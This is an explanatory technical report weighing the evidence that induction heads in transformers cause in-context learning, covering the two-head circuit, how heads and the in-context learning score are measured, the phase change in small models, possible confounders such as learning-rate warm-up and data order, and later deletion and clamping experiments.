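# Do induction heads cause in-context learning? The evidence from training timing and from changed architectures

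## In-context learning, induction heads and the claim that links them

In-context learning is a language model's use of earlier text in its input to predict later text better, with no change to the model's weights. An induction head is a small component of the model that continues repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic proposed that induction heads explain most of in-context learning. Their work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. If they are right, a mechanism that a person can follow step by step explains most of a broad and useful ability of language models.

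Part of the case that induction heads cause in-context learning is that the two appear together early in training. Another part comes from modifying the model's architecture and observing whether the two change together.

### Measuring in-context learning

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its loss at that position is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. It is zero when p is 1, and about 11.1 nats when the model spreads its probability evenly over 65,536 tokens, the vocabulary size in the Anthropic experiments.

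On average over many texts, the loss falls with position. By the five-hundredth token a model has more names, phrases and facts about the document to draw on than it had at the fiftieth. Olsson and colleagues take this fall as their meaning of in-context learning and sum it up in one number:

in-context learning score = average loss at token 50 − average loss at token 500

Suppose a model's average loss is 3.0 nats at token 50 and 2.6 nats at token 500. The score is 0.4 nats. Since e^0.4 is about 1.5, the model typically gives the right token one and a half times as much probability at the later position, roughly 7.4% against 5%. Written in this order, a higher score means more in-context learning. (The 2022 paper also prints the difference the other way round, which makes the same result negative.)

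The authors call the two positions somewhat arbitrary. Fifty tokens are enough to establish a text's language and the kind of document it is, and token 500 is near the end of the 512-token passages on which they measured loss, using 10,000 passages for each model. Because the score is a difference, it doesn't change when a model improves equally at both positions. It also leaves out anything the model gains from the first fifty tokens.

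Few-shot performance, a model's accuracy on a task when the prompt contains a few solved examples, is another common measure of in-context learning. The two measures can diverge, which is one reason *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) evaluates them separately.

### The circuit

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector for each position in the text. At first this vector encodes little more than the token at that position, and each layer then adds to it. An ordinary layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, the MLP. The MLP processes each position separately, so information can move between positions only through attention.

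An attention layer holds several heads, which run in parallel on the same input. Each head multiplies the vector at each position by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. It takes the dot product of the query at the current position with the key at every position so far, and the softmax function turns these scores into weights that sum to one. The head then multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results and writes the sum into the vector at the current position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats a head as two separable halves: the queries and keys, which determine where information comes from, and the values, which determine what information is moved. The induction circuit depends on this separation.

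They found the circuit in two-layer transformers without MLPs and illustrated it with the opening of the first Harry Potter novel. When "Mr Dursley" has occurred once in a text and "Mr" has just occurred again, the model uses two heads to predict "Dursley" (treated here as a single token, though real models split it into several).

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At "Dursley" it picks up "Mr" and writes, in effect, "preceded by Mr" into the vector there. The vector still encodes "Dursley" as well.
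2. In the second layer, the induction head computes its query at the new "Mr" from the token itself. Its key at "Dursley" comes from the part of the vector that now holds "preceded by Mr". Query and key match, and the head attends to "Dursley".
3. The value at that position carries the identity of the token, "Dursley". The head writes it into the vector at the new "Mr", and the probability of "Dursley" as the next token goes up.

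Elhage and colleagues describe the central trick as a key shifted by one token. The head attends to "Dursley" almost entirely because of the token before it, then copies "Dursley" itself. If the current token has not occurred earlier, the head attends to a start marker at the beginning of the text and has little effect. Composition is a later head's use of what an earlier head wrote, and in these small models it serves almost only to build induction heads.

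In a comment printed with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reports a test of this description on two-layer models that his group had trained. The group replaced a head's attention weights with idealised ones and measured how much of the damage from deleting the head this avoided. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending to the start marker and to exact matches recovered about 65%, and adding a rule that also matched on the last two tokens raised this to about 75%. The description therefore accounts for nearly all of the previous-token head's contribution, but about a quarter of the induction head's contribution falls outside these rules, even in such small models.

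This circuit is not the only way to produce the behaviour. In GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a variant in which the earlier head finds the previous "Mr" and passes on its position, and the later head attends one place further along. This variant also needs one head to act on the output of another.

### Why one attention layer is not enough

An induction head needs a first layer to record at "Dursley" that the previous word was "Mr". In a single ordinary attention layer, each key is computed only from the token at its own position. The score between the new "Mr" and "Dursley" can therefore depend only on those two tokens and their positions, and would be the same if the word before "Dursley" had been "Mrs" or "the". The head could attend to the earlier "Mr" instead, since those tokens match, but the value there contains no information about the word that followed.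 Adding a previous-token head to the same layer doesn't help, because the other heads compute their keys before its output is available.

One-layer models can also use context, but more crudely. Elhage and colleagues showed that a one-layer transformer without MLPs amounts to a table of word pairs plus a set of skip-trigrams, rules of the form "if A appeared anywhere earlier and the current token is B, make C more likely". In the model they examined, 10 of the 12 heads use these rules mostly for copying, which makes a token that has already appeared more likely wherever it would be a plausible continuation. If "Dursley" has appeared, such a model may well favour it after "Mr", because surnames follow titles. It would also favour "Potter" if that name had appeared, even if it had never followed "Mr". This is a weak form of in-context learning, so there is no reason to expect a one-layer model's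 score to be exactly zero.

Theorists have since proved a version of the argument that depends on model size. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can do the task only if it is exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer that suffices. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) states that a one-layer model cannot do the task on sequences of N tokens if its size grows more slowly than N. These results describe how size must grow, so they do not settle what a one-layer model of a given width can do on short texts. The evidence for such cases is empirical. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers, and the 2024 paper cites earlier trials in which researchers had trouble training one-layer transformers on the task but could train two-layer ones.

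To form an induction head, a one-layer model lacks only a key that reflects the preceding token. Olsson and colleagues later supplied one by changing how the model forms its keys.

### Two tests for an induction head

Reading the circuit off the weights is feasible in a two-layer model without MLPs but very hard in a large model. Olsson and colleagues therefore define an induction head by its behavior on random tokens rather than by its circuit. The head must perform prefix matching, which means it attends to the token that came right after an earlier occurrence of the current one. It must also perform copying, which means its output raises the logit of the token it attends to. A logit is the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

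To score prefix matching, they draw 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common, repeat that run four times and put a start marker in front. If Y follows X in the run, an induction head should attend from every later X to an earlier Y. The prefix-matching score is the share of the head's attention that goes to these earlier tokens, averaged over ten such sequences. To score copying, they use a single run of 25 random tokens. They compute the head's direct effect on the logits, keep only the increases relative to the average, calculate the share of the total increase that falls on the attended token, and rescale it to run from −1 to 1.

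The test is strict because random tokens have no grammar or familiar phrases to help a head that only attends to plausible next words, as in the one-layer model.

Both scores are matters of degree. One head in Anthropic's model of 13 billion parameters scores 0.85 on prefix matching and only 0.20 on copying, and the authors still count it as an induction head. The timing argument relies on plots of heads forming during training, which show only prefix matching. The two scores are generally correlated, but in the models with more than 16 layers a few heads match prefixes well and score below zero on copying, so a head with a high line on those plots may not be an induction head.

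The definition can also leave out heads with a related function. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) looked for the heads with the largest causal effect on few-shot prompts in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Some were induction heads, and several others attended to the few-shot prompts in the same way but did not show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

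### The hypothesis and its evidence

The claim that induction heads cause in-context learning has a weak form, that they cause some of it, and a strong form, that they cause most of it in transformers of any size.

The weak form is hard to doubt, because texts repeat names and phrases, and a component that copies what came next last time must help predict at least some of them. The strong form needs an additional idea, because much of what earlier text reveals about later text is not verbatim repetition. Olsson and colleagues conjecture that in larger models the same kind of head performs a fuzzy version of the rule. If A\* was followed by B\* earlier in the text, and a later A resembles A\*, the head would make the model more likely to predict a B that resembles B\*. Such a head could help the model translate word by word when the input contains an English sentence and the beginning of its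 French translation.

They offered all this as "preliminary and indirect evidence". Their case consists of six arguments based on 34 models. Some later work has been less careful. For example, *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025), a theoretical paper on induction heads, calls it "well known" that in-context learning emerges because of them.

1. Early in training the in-context learning score jumps, in the same stretch in which induction heads form (co-occurrence).
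2. When a change of architecture makes induction heads easier to form, the jump in the score shifts with them (co-perturbation).
3. Deleting induction heads from small trained models removes much of their in-context learning.
4. In large models, some heads that pass the tests on random tokens also translate or match abstract patterns.
5. The weights of small models show how the heads work, and the same mechanism could plausibly operate on more abstract features.
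6. Small and large models look alike on most of these measurements, so the simplest guess is that the same mechanism is at work in both.

This report covers the first two arguments, co-occurrence and co-perturbation. Olsson and colleagues graded their own arguments separately for small models without MLPs, small models with MLPs, and large models. They rate co-occurrence as medium, correlational evidence for all three groups. They rate co-perturbation as medium, interventional evidence for both groups of small models and as weak evidence for large models.

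In both cases the weak and strong claims get the same grade, which seems generous to the strong one. If some other mechanism formed in the same stretch of training and produced part of the jump, induction heads could still be contributing some of the gain, but the timing would not show that they contribute most of it.

The grades also show how heavily the case for large models depends on the first argument, co-occurrence. The authors ran no deletions on their large models. For the claim that induction heads cause most in-context learning in those models, they grade the fourth argument as plausibility and the sixth as analogy, and they give the third and fifth no grade. Their overall grade for that claim is "medium, correlational", the same as for co-occurrence alone.

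## The phase change in models of one to six layers

The most detailed record of the timing comes from twelve small transformers that Olsson and colleagues trained for this purpose. Six have only attention layers and are one to six layers deep. The other six have the same depths but also contain MLPs. Every model uses vectors of 768 numbers and 12 heads per layer, so the twelve differ only in depth and in whether they have MLPs. Olsson and colleagues trained each model for 10,000 steps on about 10 billion tokens and saved a snapshot every 50 steps, for a total of 200 per model. A change that takes a billion tokens spans about 20 snapshots, enough to show the shape of the curve.

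The training text consisted of filtered web pages, internet books and several smaller sources, with about 10% Python code, and no model saw the same text twice. The researchers trained each of the twelve models once, on the same passages in the same order, so the results are less independent than those of twelve separate experiments. If an unusual batch of text had set off the change, it would have reached every model at the same step. The same change also appeared in small models trained on a second dataset, which contained only internet books, so a quirk of the first dataset is an unlikely cause.

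### Four changes in one stretch of training

Early in training, the in-context learning score is below 0.15 nats. Over a short stretch of training it climbs to about 0.4 nats, then stays there until training ends. After the climb, the probability of the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50, up from at most 1.16 times as high early in training.

Positions 50 and 500 are arbitrary, so Olsson and colleagues also measured how fast the loss falls with position throughout the text. Before the phase change, the loss largely stops falling at around token 50, but afterwards it keeps falling well past that point. Small models therefore begin training almost unable to use more than a few dozen tokens of context, and they gain this ability quite suddenly.

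After the phase change, the in-context learning score stays level only because loss at token 50 and loss at token 500 keep falling by about the same amount. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" notes that taking 0.4 nats off an already low loss is probably harder than taking it off a high one, so new mechanisms could contribute later in training without changing the score. The paper therefore presents its case as stronger for the moment of the phase change than for the end of training.

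Over the same stretch of training, the prefix-matching scores of a few heads rise abruptly, while most heads never reach a high score. In the attention-only models these few heads are in the last layer, and in the five- and six-layer models with MLPs more of them are in the second-to-last. A second measure, computed from the weights, agrees well with the prefix-matching score in small models. Multiplying the matrices along the path from a previous-token head to the later head's keys gives a table of how strongly the later head matches each possible current token with each possible preceding token. The measure is the sum of the diagonal entries, which show how strongly each token matches itself, and it is large and positive for a head that matches prefixes.

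The third change is a bump in the training loss. A training curve normally falls fast and then more and more slowly, but here it steepens again for a while before flattening out, which happens nowhere else in training. Because the curve averages over thousands of tokens, a model could learn arithmetic without visibly changing it, so a visible bump means that a great many predictions changed. The bump is also where the deeper models' curves first separate from the one-layer model's.

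The fourth change is in which tokens a model is improving on. Olsson and colleagues tracked this with principal component analysis, a standard way to plot many-dimensional data in two dimensions.

1. They took 10,000 passages and picked one token at random in each, keeping the same choice for every model.
2. They ran a snapshot on all the passages and recorded its loss on each chosen token. The snapshot is now a list of 10,000 numbers, or a point in a space with 10,000 dimensions.
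3. They repeated this for all 200 snapshots of all twelve models, which gives a table with 2,400 rows and 10,000 columns.
4. The analysis finds the direction in which the 2,400 points are most spread out, and then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread.
5. Each snapshot's position along these two directions gives it a place on the page. Joining one model's snapshots in order draws its path through training.

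As long as a model improves on the same tokens in the same proportions, its path is straight, so a bend means that the mix has changed. Every model with two or more layers turns sharply in the window where its score jumps, while the one-layer models do not. However, the plot shows only two directions in a 10,000-dimensional space, chosen to capture the most spread across the twelve models. Because ten of those models go through the phase change, the two directions are likely to display whatever the ten have in common. The bend is good evidence that the change is large, but it is prominent in the plot partly because of how the directions were chosen.

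One-layer models show none of the four changes. They form no induction heads, and their score never rises much. They had the same data and training schedule as the deeper models, so neither the data nor the schedule can produce the phase change on its own. Olsson and colleagues still call the comparison weak evidence, because one-layer models could differ from deeper ones in many ways.

The list of four also makes the evidence look broader than it is. The window was chosen from the slope of the in-context learning score, so the score's jump falls inside it by construction. The loss curve and the paths come from the same 10,000 passages as the score, and a large enough change in the model's predictions would show up in all three. Only the prefix-matching scores are measured separately, from the heads' attention on random tokens. The finding is therefore that the models' predictions change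 abruptly in the same window in which some heads begin to match prefixes.

### What gets easier and what gets harder

To see what kind of predictions change, Olsson and colleagues compared the log-probability of each token in the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel at the start and end of the phase change. Most of the differences were in tokens that occur more than once in the paragraph.

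During the phase change, the loss falls on some tokens and rises on others. The models split "The Dursleys" into four tokens, the last of which is "leys". The phrase occurs several times, and the loss on a later "leys" drops steeply. The loss rises on the token after "Mrs" in the first "Mrs Potter". "Mrs" has occurred twice by then, both times before "Dursley", and the model now predicts "D", the first piece of "Dursley".

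Almost any kind of progress could explain the improvement on "leys". The model might have learned more about how names are spelled, learned about the Dursleys from its training text, or become better at English in general. The mistake on "Potter" after "Mrs" is more informative, because hardly any of these changes would make a prediction worse. A model that knew more about the novel, or made better use of the previous sentence, which mentions the Potters, should find "Potter" easier to predict. A rule that repeats whatever followed "Mrs" last time would make this particular mistake, but it would still lower the average loss as long as repeating the earlier continuation is right more often than not.

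The cruder copying heads in one-layer models might make a similar mistake, since "Dursley" has appeared more often than "Potter" by this point. But one-layer models don't go through a phase change.

The authors call the passage "anecdata" and offer it only for intuition, but they still conclude that the models behave exactly as one would expect if induction heads contributed most of in-context learning. That conclusion is too strong, because the same two tokens would move in the same directions if the heads contributed a third of it. The example shows what kind of rule the models acquire, but not how much of the 0.4 nats that rule accounts for.

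### Checking the size and date of the jump

Olsson and colleagues write that over 75% of final in-context learning forms in the window, and that one might "naively" take this as the share due to induction heads. Their rounded numbers guarantee only a smaller share, because a rise from 0.15 to 0.4 nats is 62.5% of the final score. For the share to exceed 75%, the score at the start of the window must be below 0.1 nats. That is compatible with the reported "less than 0.15", but the text gives no exact starting values.

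Both percentages are above one half, so "most" is still accurate after the correction. However, they measure only when the gain occurs, not how much of it the induction heads cause.

The paper is less consistent about when the phase change happens. The main text gives a range of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, while the section on model details gives 1 to 3 billion for the small models. These ranges overlap by only half a billion tokens. The main text's range may be meant to cover models of all sizes, since the paper applies it to large models too.

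For the small models, the earlier range fits better with the authors' other statements. At step 4,750, after about 5 billion tokens, they reduced weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights towards zero during training. They dismiss this as a cause of the phase change because it comes well afterwards. That argument holds if the phase change ends at 3 billion tokens, but not if it ends at 5 billion.

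The learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights, rises over the first 1.5 billion tokens. If the earlier range is used, this warm-up ends inside the window. The main text's claim that no scheduled change corresponds to the phase change therefore needs a qualification for the small models, although the one-layer models had the same warm-up and showed no jump.

None of this undoes the coincidence. For each model, the paper plots every measurement against the same count of training tokens and shades the same window, so a wrong label in the text would shift all the curves together. But the paper relies on judging the match by eye. With a snapshot every 50 million tokens, it could have reported how far apart the steepest points of the two curves lie and which comes first. It doesn't, so "the same window" can hide a gap of several hundred million tokens.

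### Removing the heads

In the small models, Olsson and colleagues could test causation as well as timing, by deleting heads one at a time and measuring the effect at each snapshot. They ran the model once and saved every head's attention weights. They then ran it again with the chosen head's output set to zero and all attention weights held at their saved values, so that the deletion could not change where later heads attend. In the attention-only models, almost all of the in-context learning came from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Deleting most other heads raised the in-context learning score, apparently because a model that is worse at ordinary prediction has more left to gain from context. They also tested whether deleting a head reverses the phase change as a whole. They took the change in loss on each of 10,000 chosen tokens from the start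 of the phase change window to its end, and scaled this list to length one to make a "before-and-after" vector. They then listed the change in loss that the deletion caused on each of the same tokens, without scaling it, and took the dot product of the two lists. For induction heads the result is negative, which means that, on balance, deleting the head changes the losses in the opposite direction to the phase change. This is evidence that induction heads help cause the phase change, at least in models of this size, and don't merely form at the same time.

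The evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning is stronger for attention-only models than for models with MLPs. Without MLPs, and with the attention patterns frozen, a model's logits are very nearly a sum of contributions from its heads, so removing one head measures what that head adds. An MLP can combine the outputs of several heads in ways that do not add up. Removing a head might disrupt an MLP that did not rely on it for in-context learning, or it might do little harm because a second head supplies enough for the MLP to work. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" calls induction heads the primary mechanism in small attention-only models and describes the evidence for small models with MLPs as only suggestive.

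Some of the individual results are also odd, and the authors list them as unexplained:

- In the six-layer attention-only model, a head that is not an induction head develops in the second half of training, and deleting it has an effect similar to reversing the phase change.
- In the six-layer model with MLPs, one induction head has the opposite effect on the score from the others.
- In the four-layer model with MLPs, no heads stand out as sharply as in the other models.

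The first case matters most for the strong claim because it shows that, even without MLPs, a head that doesn't meet the definition of an induction head can develop some of the same functions long after the score has leveled off.

### Replications of the heads and of the timing

Olsson and colleagues printed two comments by outside researchers under the heading "Replication", one of them by Adam Scherlis. Besides the test with idealised attention weights, he reports that induction heads appeared reliably in his group's two-layer models, often with one previous-token head in the first layer and one induction head in the second. The group traced the connection between the two heads in the weights and found that it roughly matched the circuit Elhage and colleagues had described. They also noticed that the copying was somewhat fuzzy and extended to tokens with similar meanings. The model was small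 and had no MLPs, so this lends a little support to the idea that the same heads can do more than repeat text word for word.

Tom Lieberum applied the behavioural definition to the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo and found likely induction heads, mostly from the middle layers onwards. He gave GPT2-XL and the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo a long Harry Potter prompt in which the first paragraph is repeated later. In each model, he points to a head that attends from virtually every token of the repeated paragraph to the token that followed it in the first copy. He also found that models easily learn induction on artificial data with a context of only four tokens. He suspects that how readily the heads form depends on how useful repetition is in the data rather than on the model.

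Both comments confirm that the heads exist and behave as described, and Scherlis's also confirms the circuit. Neither comment replicates the phase change, because neither reports an in-context learning score or tracks the heads during training.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, trained an attention-only model with two layers and about 3 million parameters and followed the timing of the phase change. They divided training into stages, with boundaries at points where the curve of a quantity called the local learning coefficient levels off. This coefficient is lower when there are more ways to shift the weights slightly without changing the loss. They placed the boundaries without looking at the in-context learning score.

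The model first learned which tokens tend to follow which, until step 900, and then learned common short phrases, until step 6,500. The attention of its previous-token heads sharpened between steps 6,500 and 17,000. Prefix-matching scores and in-context learning both rose between steps 8,500 and 17,000. Runs with other random seeds went through similar stages. This partly addresses a weakness of the 2022 experiments, which trained each model only once.

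The match is still coarse, because the stage in which both measures rise lasts 8,500 steps, half of all training up to the end of that stage. Hoogland and colleagues also found that the heads that later form the circuit begin to compose before step 6,500, earlier than any measurable change in the model's predictions or attention patterns, so the jump in prefix matching comes at the end of a longer process.

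*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) describes a two-layer attention-only model in which one induction head forms several thousand steps after another. The researchers disabled each head in turn by replacing its output with its average, and tracked the in-context learning score over training. With either head disabled, the score improved when the other head formed. If an unrelated mechanism developing in the same stretch of training had caused the improvement, its timing would not have depended on which head was disabled. The result covers only one model and two heads, but it links the timing of the improvement to particular heads much more closely than a shaded window of training steps can.

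## What else changes in the same stretch of training

In small attention-only models, deletion experiments link the gain in in-context learning directly to induction heads. For larger models the evidence is mostly timing, so something else that happened over the same few billion tokens could have caused the gain, or both the gain and the heads. The training schedule changed in that period, the models were all training on the same text, and they may have been learning something more general than induction.

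### Warm-up and weight decay

A scheduled change to a training setting could speed up several unrelated processes at once and make their curves rise together. In the small models of 2022, the cut in weight decay or the learning-rate warm-up could have had this effect.

The cut in weight decay at 5 billion tokens can easily be ruled out as the cause of the phase change. The cut produces a slight deviation about halfway along the loss curves, at the same point in every model, as expected from a scheduled change. But the phase change does not occur in the one-layer models, and both of the windows that Olsson and colleagues give for it open long before the cut.

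Warm-up is harder to rule out as a confounder, because it ends inside the earlier of those windows and a rising learning rate can itself cause sudden changes. For any set of weights there is a learning rate above which updates overshoot, and this limit depends on sharpness, a measure of how strongly the loss curves around those weights. *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (2024) analyzes plain stochastic gradient descent and describes how the rising rate can push training past the limit, sometimes more than once. Each crossing causes a brief instability, after which training is stable at a higher rate. A longer warm-up delays the first crossing and makes the instabilities milder. An irregularity in the loss during warm-up may therefore have nothing to do with a new circuit. Such an instability is unlikely to teach particular heads to match prefixes on random tokens, but it might make several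 changes already under way happen sooner, which would be enough to confound the evidence from timing.

The best evidence against this explanation is a model trained without warm-up. Hoogland and colleagues kept the learning rate at 0.001 for all 50,000 steps, and prefix matching and in-context learning still rose in the same stage, between steps 8,500 and 17,000. Each step used 100 passages of 1,024 tokens, so this stage ran from about 0.87 to 1.74 billion tokens. That overlaps the earlier of the two windows from 2022, even though the model was smaller and had a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens.

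*Learning to Read Out* (2026) tested the effect of warm-up length directly by halving a language model's warm-up from 1,430 steps to 715. It tracked when the model's internal features appeared and replaced one another, using a crosscoder, a tool that learns one shared dictionary of features for many snapshots of the model. The timing stayed the same, although the loss at the step of fastest feature turnover was 0.52 nats lower with the short warm-up. The experiment did not single out induction heads, so it provides only indirect support.

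Warm-up may therefore have shifted when the phase change occurred in the 2022 models, but it is unlikely to be why the two curves rise together.

### The order of the training text

The twelve small models also trained on the same text in the same order. The one-layer models nearly rule out the schedule as an explanation, but they don't rule out the text. A stretch full of repeated phrases might teach induction to every model that can learn it, and the one-layer models wouldn't change because they can't learn it.

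A single odd batch is unlikely to explain the phase change, though it could have started it. Each step used about a million tokens, so a phase change lasting 2 billion tokens spans some 2,000 steps.

Olsson and colleagues saw the same phase change in models trained only on internet books, so no particular batch in the first dataset can have caused it. But the books-only models, like the earlier ones, all saw their text in the same order, so the small-model results of 2022 cover only two independent sequences of text.

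Hoogland and colleagues add five more training runs on a third body of text, a filtered part of a public dataset called the Pile. Each run had different initial weights and a different batch order. All five passed through the same first four stages, and in three of them the last stage split into two. The published curves for these runs show the loss and the local learning coefficient, but not the heads or the in-context learning score. The runs are therefore good evidence that the stages recur when the batch order changes, but weaker evidence that the heads and the score move together every time. Experiments that deliberately alter the content of the data, rather than its order, do change when the heads form.

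### A shared cause: learning to compose

Olsson and colleagues themselves raise a deeper objection, that the phase change may be when a model learns composition in general, meaning that later heads start to use the output of earlier ones. Induction heads need composition, but many other circuits might too, so the improvement in in-context learning could come from all of them together.

Two causal graphs describe the alternatives. In a chain, learning to compose leads to induction heads, and induction heads lead to the gain. In a fork, learning to compose leads to induction heads along one branch and to other composed circuits along another, and most of the gain comes from the other circuits. The induction heads would then be a by-product that appears on time and contributes little. The graphs predict the same thing for an ordinary training run and different things for interventions:

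| What the experimenter does | Prediction of the chain | Prediction of the fork |
|---|---|---|
| Watches an ordinary training run | Heads and score rise together | Heads and score rise together |
| Deletes the induction heads after training | Most of the gain disappears | Most of the gain remains |
| Gives a model induction heads but no composition | The model gains | The model gains nothing |
| Allows composition but prevents induction heads | The model gains little | The model gains almost as much as usual |

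We can't tell which explanation is right by finding the same co-occurrence in more models. Both explanations could also be partly right, in which case each intervention would have a partial effect.

Deletion experiments in small attention-only models already favour the view that induction heads cause in-context learning. The two-layer model in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* also supports this view, because when one induction head was disabled, the in-context learning score still improved as the other formed. The one-layer model with smeared keys tests whether composition itself matters, since it has no composition and should gain nothing if composition is necessary.

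In a two-layer attention-only model, the only other possible cause of the large gain in in-context learning that Olsson and colleagues can find is the basic copying head, and one-layer models have copying heads without showing that gain. But the number of possible circuits grows quickly with model size. Two layers of 12 heads contain 144 pairs in which a later head could read from an earlier one. Six layers of 12 heads contain 2,160 such pairs, and Anthropic's largest model, with 40 layers of 40 heads, contains about 1.25 million. If all heads that read from earlier ones form during the phase change, then above some model size the ones that do not perform induction might together account for more of the gain than the induction heads do. Olsson and colleagues call this the most compelling alternative they see.

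Composition can be measured from the weights, which makes it possible to check whether it appears as a general skill. Hoogland and colleagues use a score that Elhage and colleagues introduced:

composition score = ‖M W‖ / (‖M‖ ‖W‖)

W is the matrix that determines what the earlier head writes, and M is the matrix the later head uses to compare queries and keys. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high when the earlier head writes in directions that the later head responds to strongly.

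By this measure, the heads that will form the induction circuit begin to compose at least 2,000 steps before the stage in which the in-context learning score rises. As the circuit matures, the induction heads compose less with other first-layer heads, so composition narrows to a few pairs. Neither result fits the simplest version of the fork, in which a model benefits as soon as it learns to compose heads. But this model has only two layers of eight heads, which leaves little room for other circuits, and the measurement doesn't show what happens in a model with a million pairs of heads.

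### What comes before the jump and what comes with it

The same two-layer model gives the clearest order of events. The token counts in this table follow from the number of tokens per step.

| Training steps | Billions of tokens | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | 0–0.09 | The model learns which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | 0.09–0.67 | The model starts to use position and learns common short phrases; future circuit heads begin to compose |
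| 6,500–8,500 | 0.67–0.87 | Two previous-token heads sharpen |
| 8,500–17,000 | 0.87–1.74 | The previous-token heads sharpen further, two induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| 17,000–50,000 | 1.74–5.12 | The researchers found no further significant change |

At step 900 the model's predictions are within 0.3 nats of the best possible from pairs of tokens alone. Until then, deleting all information about position makes no noticeable difference to the loss, but afterwards it raises the loss more and more. In this later stage the model is learning sequences of three and four tokens, such as the pieces "L", "in" and "ux" that make up "Linux". According to *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, it also learns skip n-grams, which are phrases with gaps in them. So before the model builds an induction head, it uses context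 in something like the crude way that one-layer models do.

Hoogland and colleagues trained a one-layer model for comparison. At the same checkpoint, step 900, it too had its best score on pairs, began to use position and started to improve on the same short phrases. These early changes need only one layer, so they are unlikely to have caused a jump that ordinary one-layer models never show.

The one-layer model also weakens one piece of the 2022 evidence. Its local learning coefficient drops between steps 400 and 900, and a noticeable bump in the loss follows. Olsson and colleagues had found a bump only in models with two or more layers. The small vocabulary may account for part of the difference. Each pair of tokens is more frequent when there are fewer kinds of token, and the researchers suspect this makes the end of the first stage more prominent. Either way, a bump in the loss does not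 by itself show that induction heads are forming.

Both parts of the circuit change during the jump, with the previous-token heads in the first layer still sharpening as the induction heads form in the second. The induction heads depend on the previous-token heads for their keys, so it would be arbitrary to credit the gain to the induction heads alone.

The measurement is also slightly in doubt. The appendix defines the prefix-matching score as attention from the second A back to the first A, but an induction head should attend to the B that came after the first A. The wording may be a slip, but a score computed as described would pick out heads that find repeated tokens, which is only part of what an induction head does. The researchers also say that their measures could have missed other developments, so the table lists only what they looked for and found.

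### Why a gradual process looks sudden

Natural text contains so many regularities that it's hard to isolate the formation of one circuit. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) used a task that a model can solve only by matching and copying. Each input shows two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then repeats one of the characters. The model must give that character's label. There are 50 characters and five labels, paired at random in each input, so memorising the pairs doesn't help. The model has two attention layers and no MLPs.

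At first the loss falls until the model is right half the time. By then it has learned to choose between the two labels in the input, whereas guessing among all five would be right 20% of the time. Accuracy stays at 50% for a long while. Then the loss drops almost to zero, accuracy rises to 99.99%, and the heads in the second layer begin to attend to the correct label. The plateau and the drop occur even though the model sees no natural text and has no second, unrelated ability to learn.

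Simple arithmetic explains the shape. Suppose three numbers a, b and c should multiply to 1, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent increases a at the rate (1 − abc) × bc and updates b and c in the same way. If all three start at 0.01, bc is 0.0001, so a hardly moves even though the product is far from 1.

1. The numbers need about 90 units of training time to reach 0.1. The loss began at 0.5 and is now 0.499.
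2. Another 8 units bring them to 0.5, and the loss to 0.38.
3. In 1.4 more units they reach 0.9, and the loss falls to 0.04.

The drop occurred only because each number had become large enough for improvements in the others to make a difference. If b and c are 1 from the beginning, a grows at the rate 1 − a, which is fastest at the start, and rises smoothly to 0.9 in 2.3 units with no plateau. With only c fixed at 1, the same growth takes 5.3 units and a short plateau remains.

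Singh and colleagues use this model with three vectors in place of three numbers, and prove that the plateau comes from a saddle point, where the loss surface is flat but not at a minimum. An induction circuit has the same structure. The head must attend to the right place and copy the right thing, and doing one perfectly is useless without the other. Each part therefore gets a strong training signal only once the others partly work.

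They tested whether the circuit behaves this way by clamping parts of it. At every training step, they overwrote chosen activations with the values a finished circuit would produce, and the rest of the network learned with those values in place. These runs kept only one head in the second layer. With nothing clamped, the drop takes about 200,000 steps.

- With perfect attention to the previous token supplied from the start, the curve keeps a similar shape.
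- With the whole first-layer part supplied, including the copying of the previous token forward, the drop takes about 75,000 steps.
- With the final copying of the label supplied, there is a short plateau and then a drop over about 50,000 steps.
- With the first-layer part and the final copying both supplied, the head has only to learn the match, and the curve is close to a smooth exponential.
- With the first-layer part and the match supplied, the head has only to learn to copy, and the curve is a smooth exponential.

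They conclude that the first layer, the match and the copy interact. In these runs, copying takes time to learn, though earlier accounts had mostly treated it as easy. Adding more labels delays the copy, while adding more characters delays the match.

The clamping results weaken the case for an outside trigger, since parts that improve smoothly can produce a sudden drop in loss without a schedule or an unusual batch causing it. But they don't single out induction heads, because any circuit whose parts depend on one another should show the same plateau and drop. Circuits that share a part may also tend to form at about the same time. If several of them need a previous-token head, all of them become easier to learn once that head has formed. This shared-cause objection is more specific than "learning to compose", and clamping one circuit on a task that needs only that circuit can't rule it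 out.

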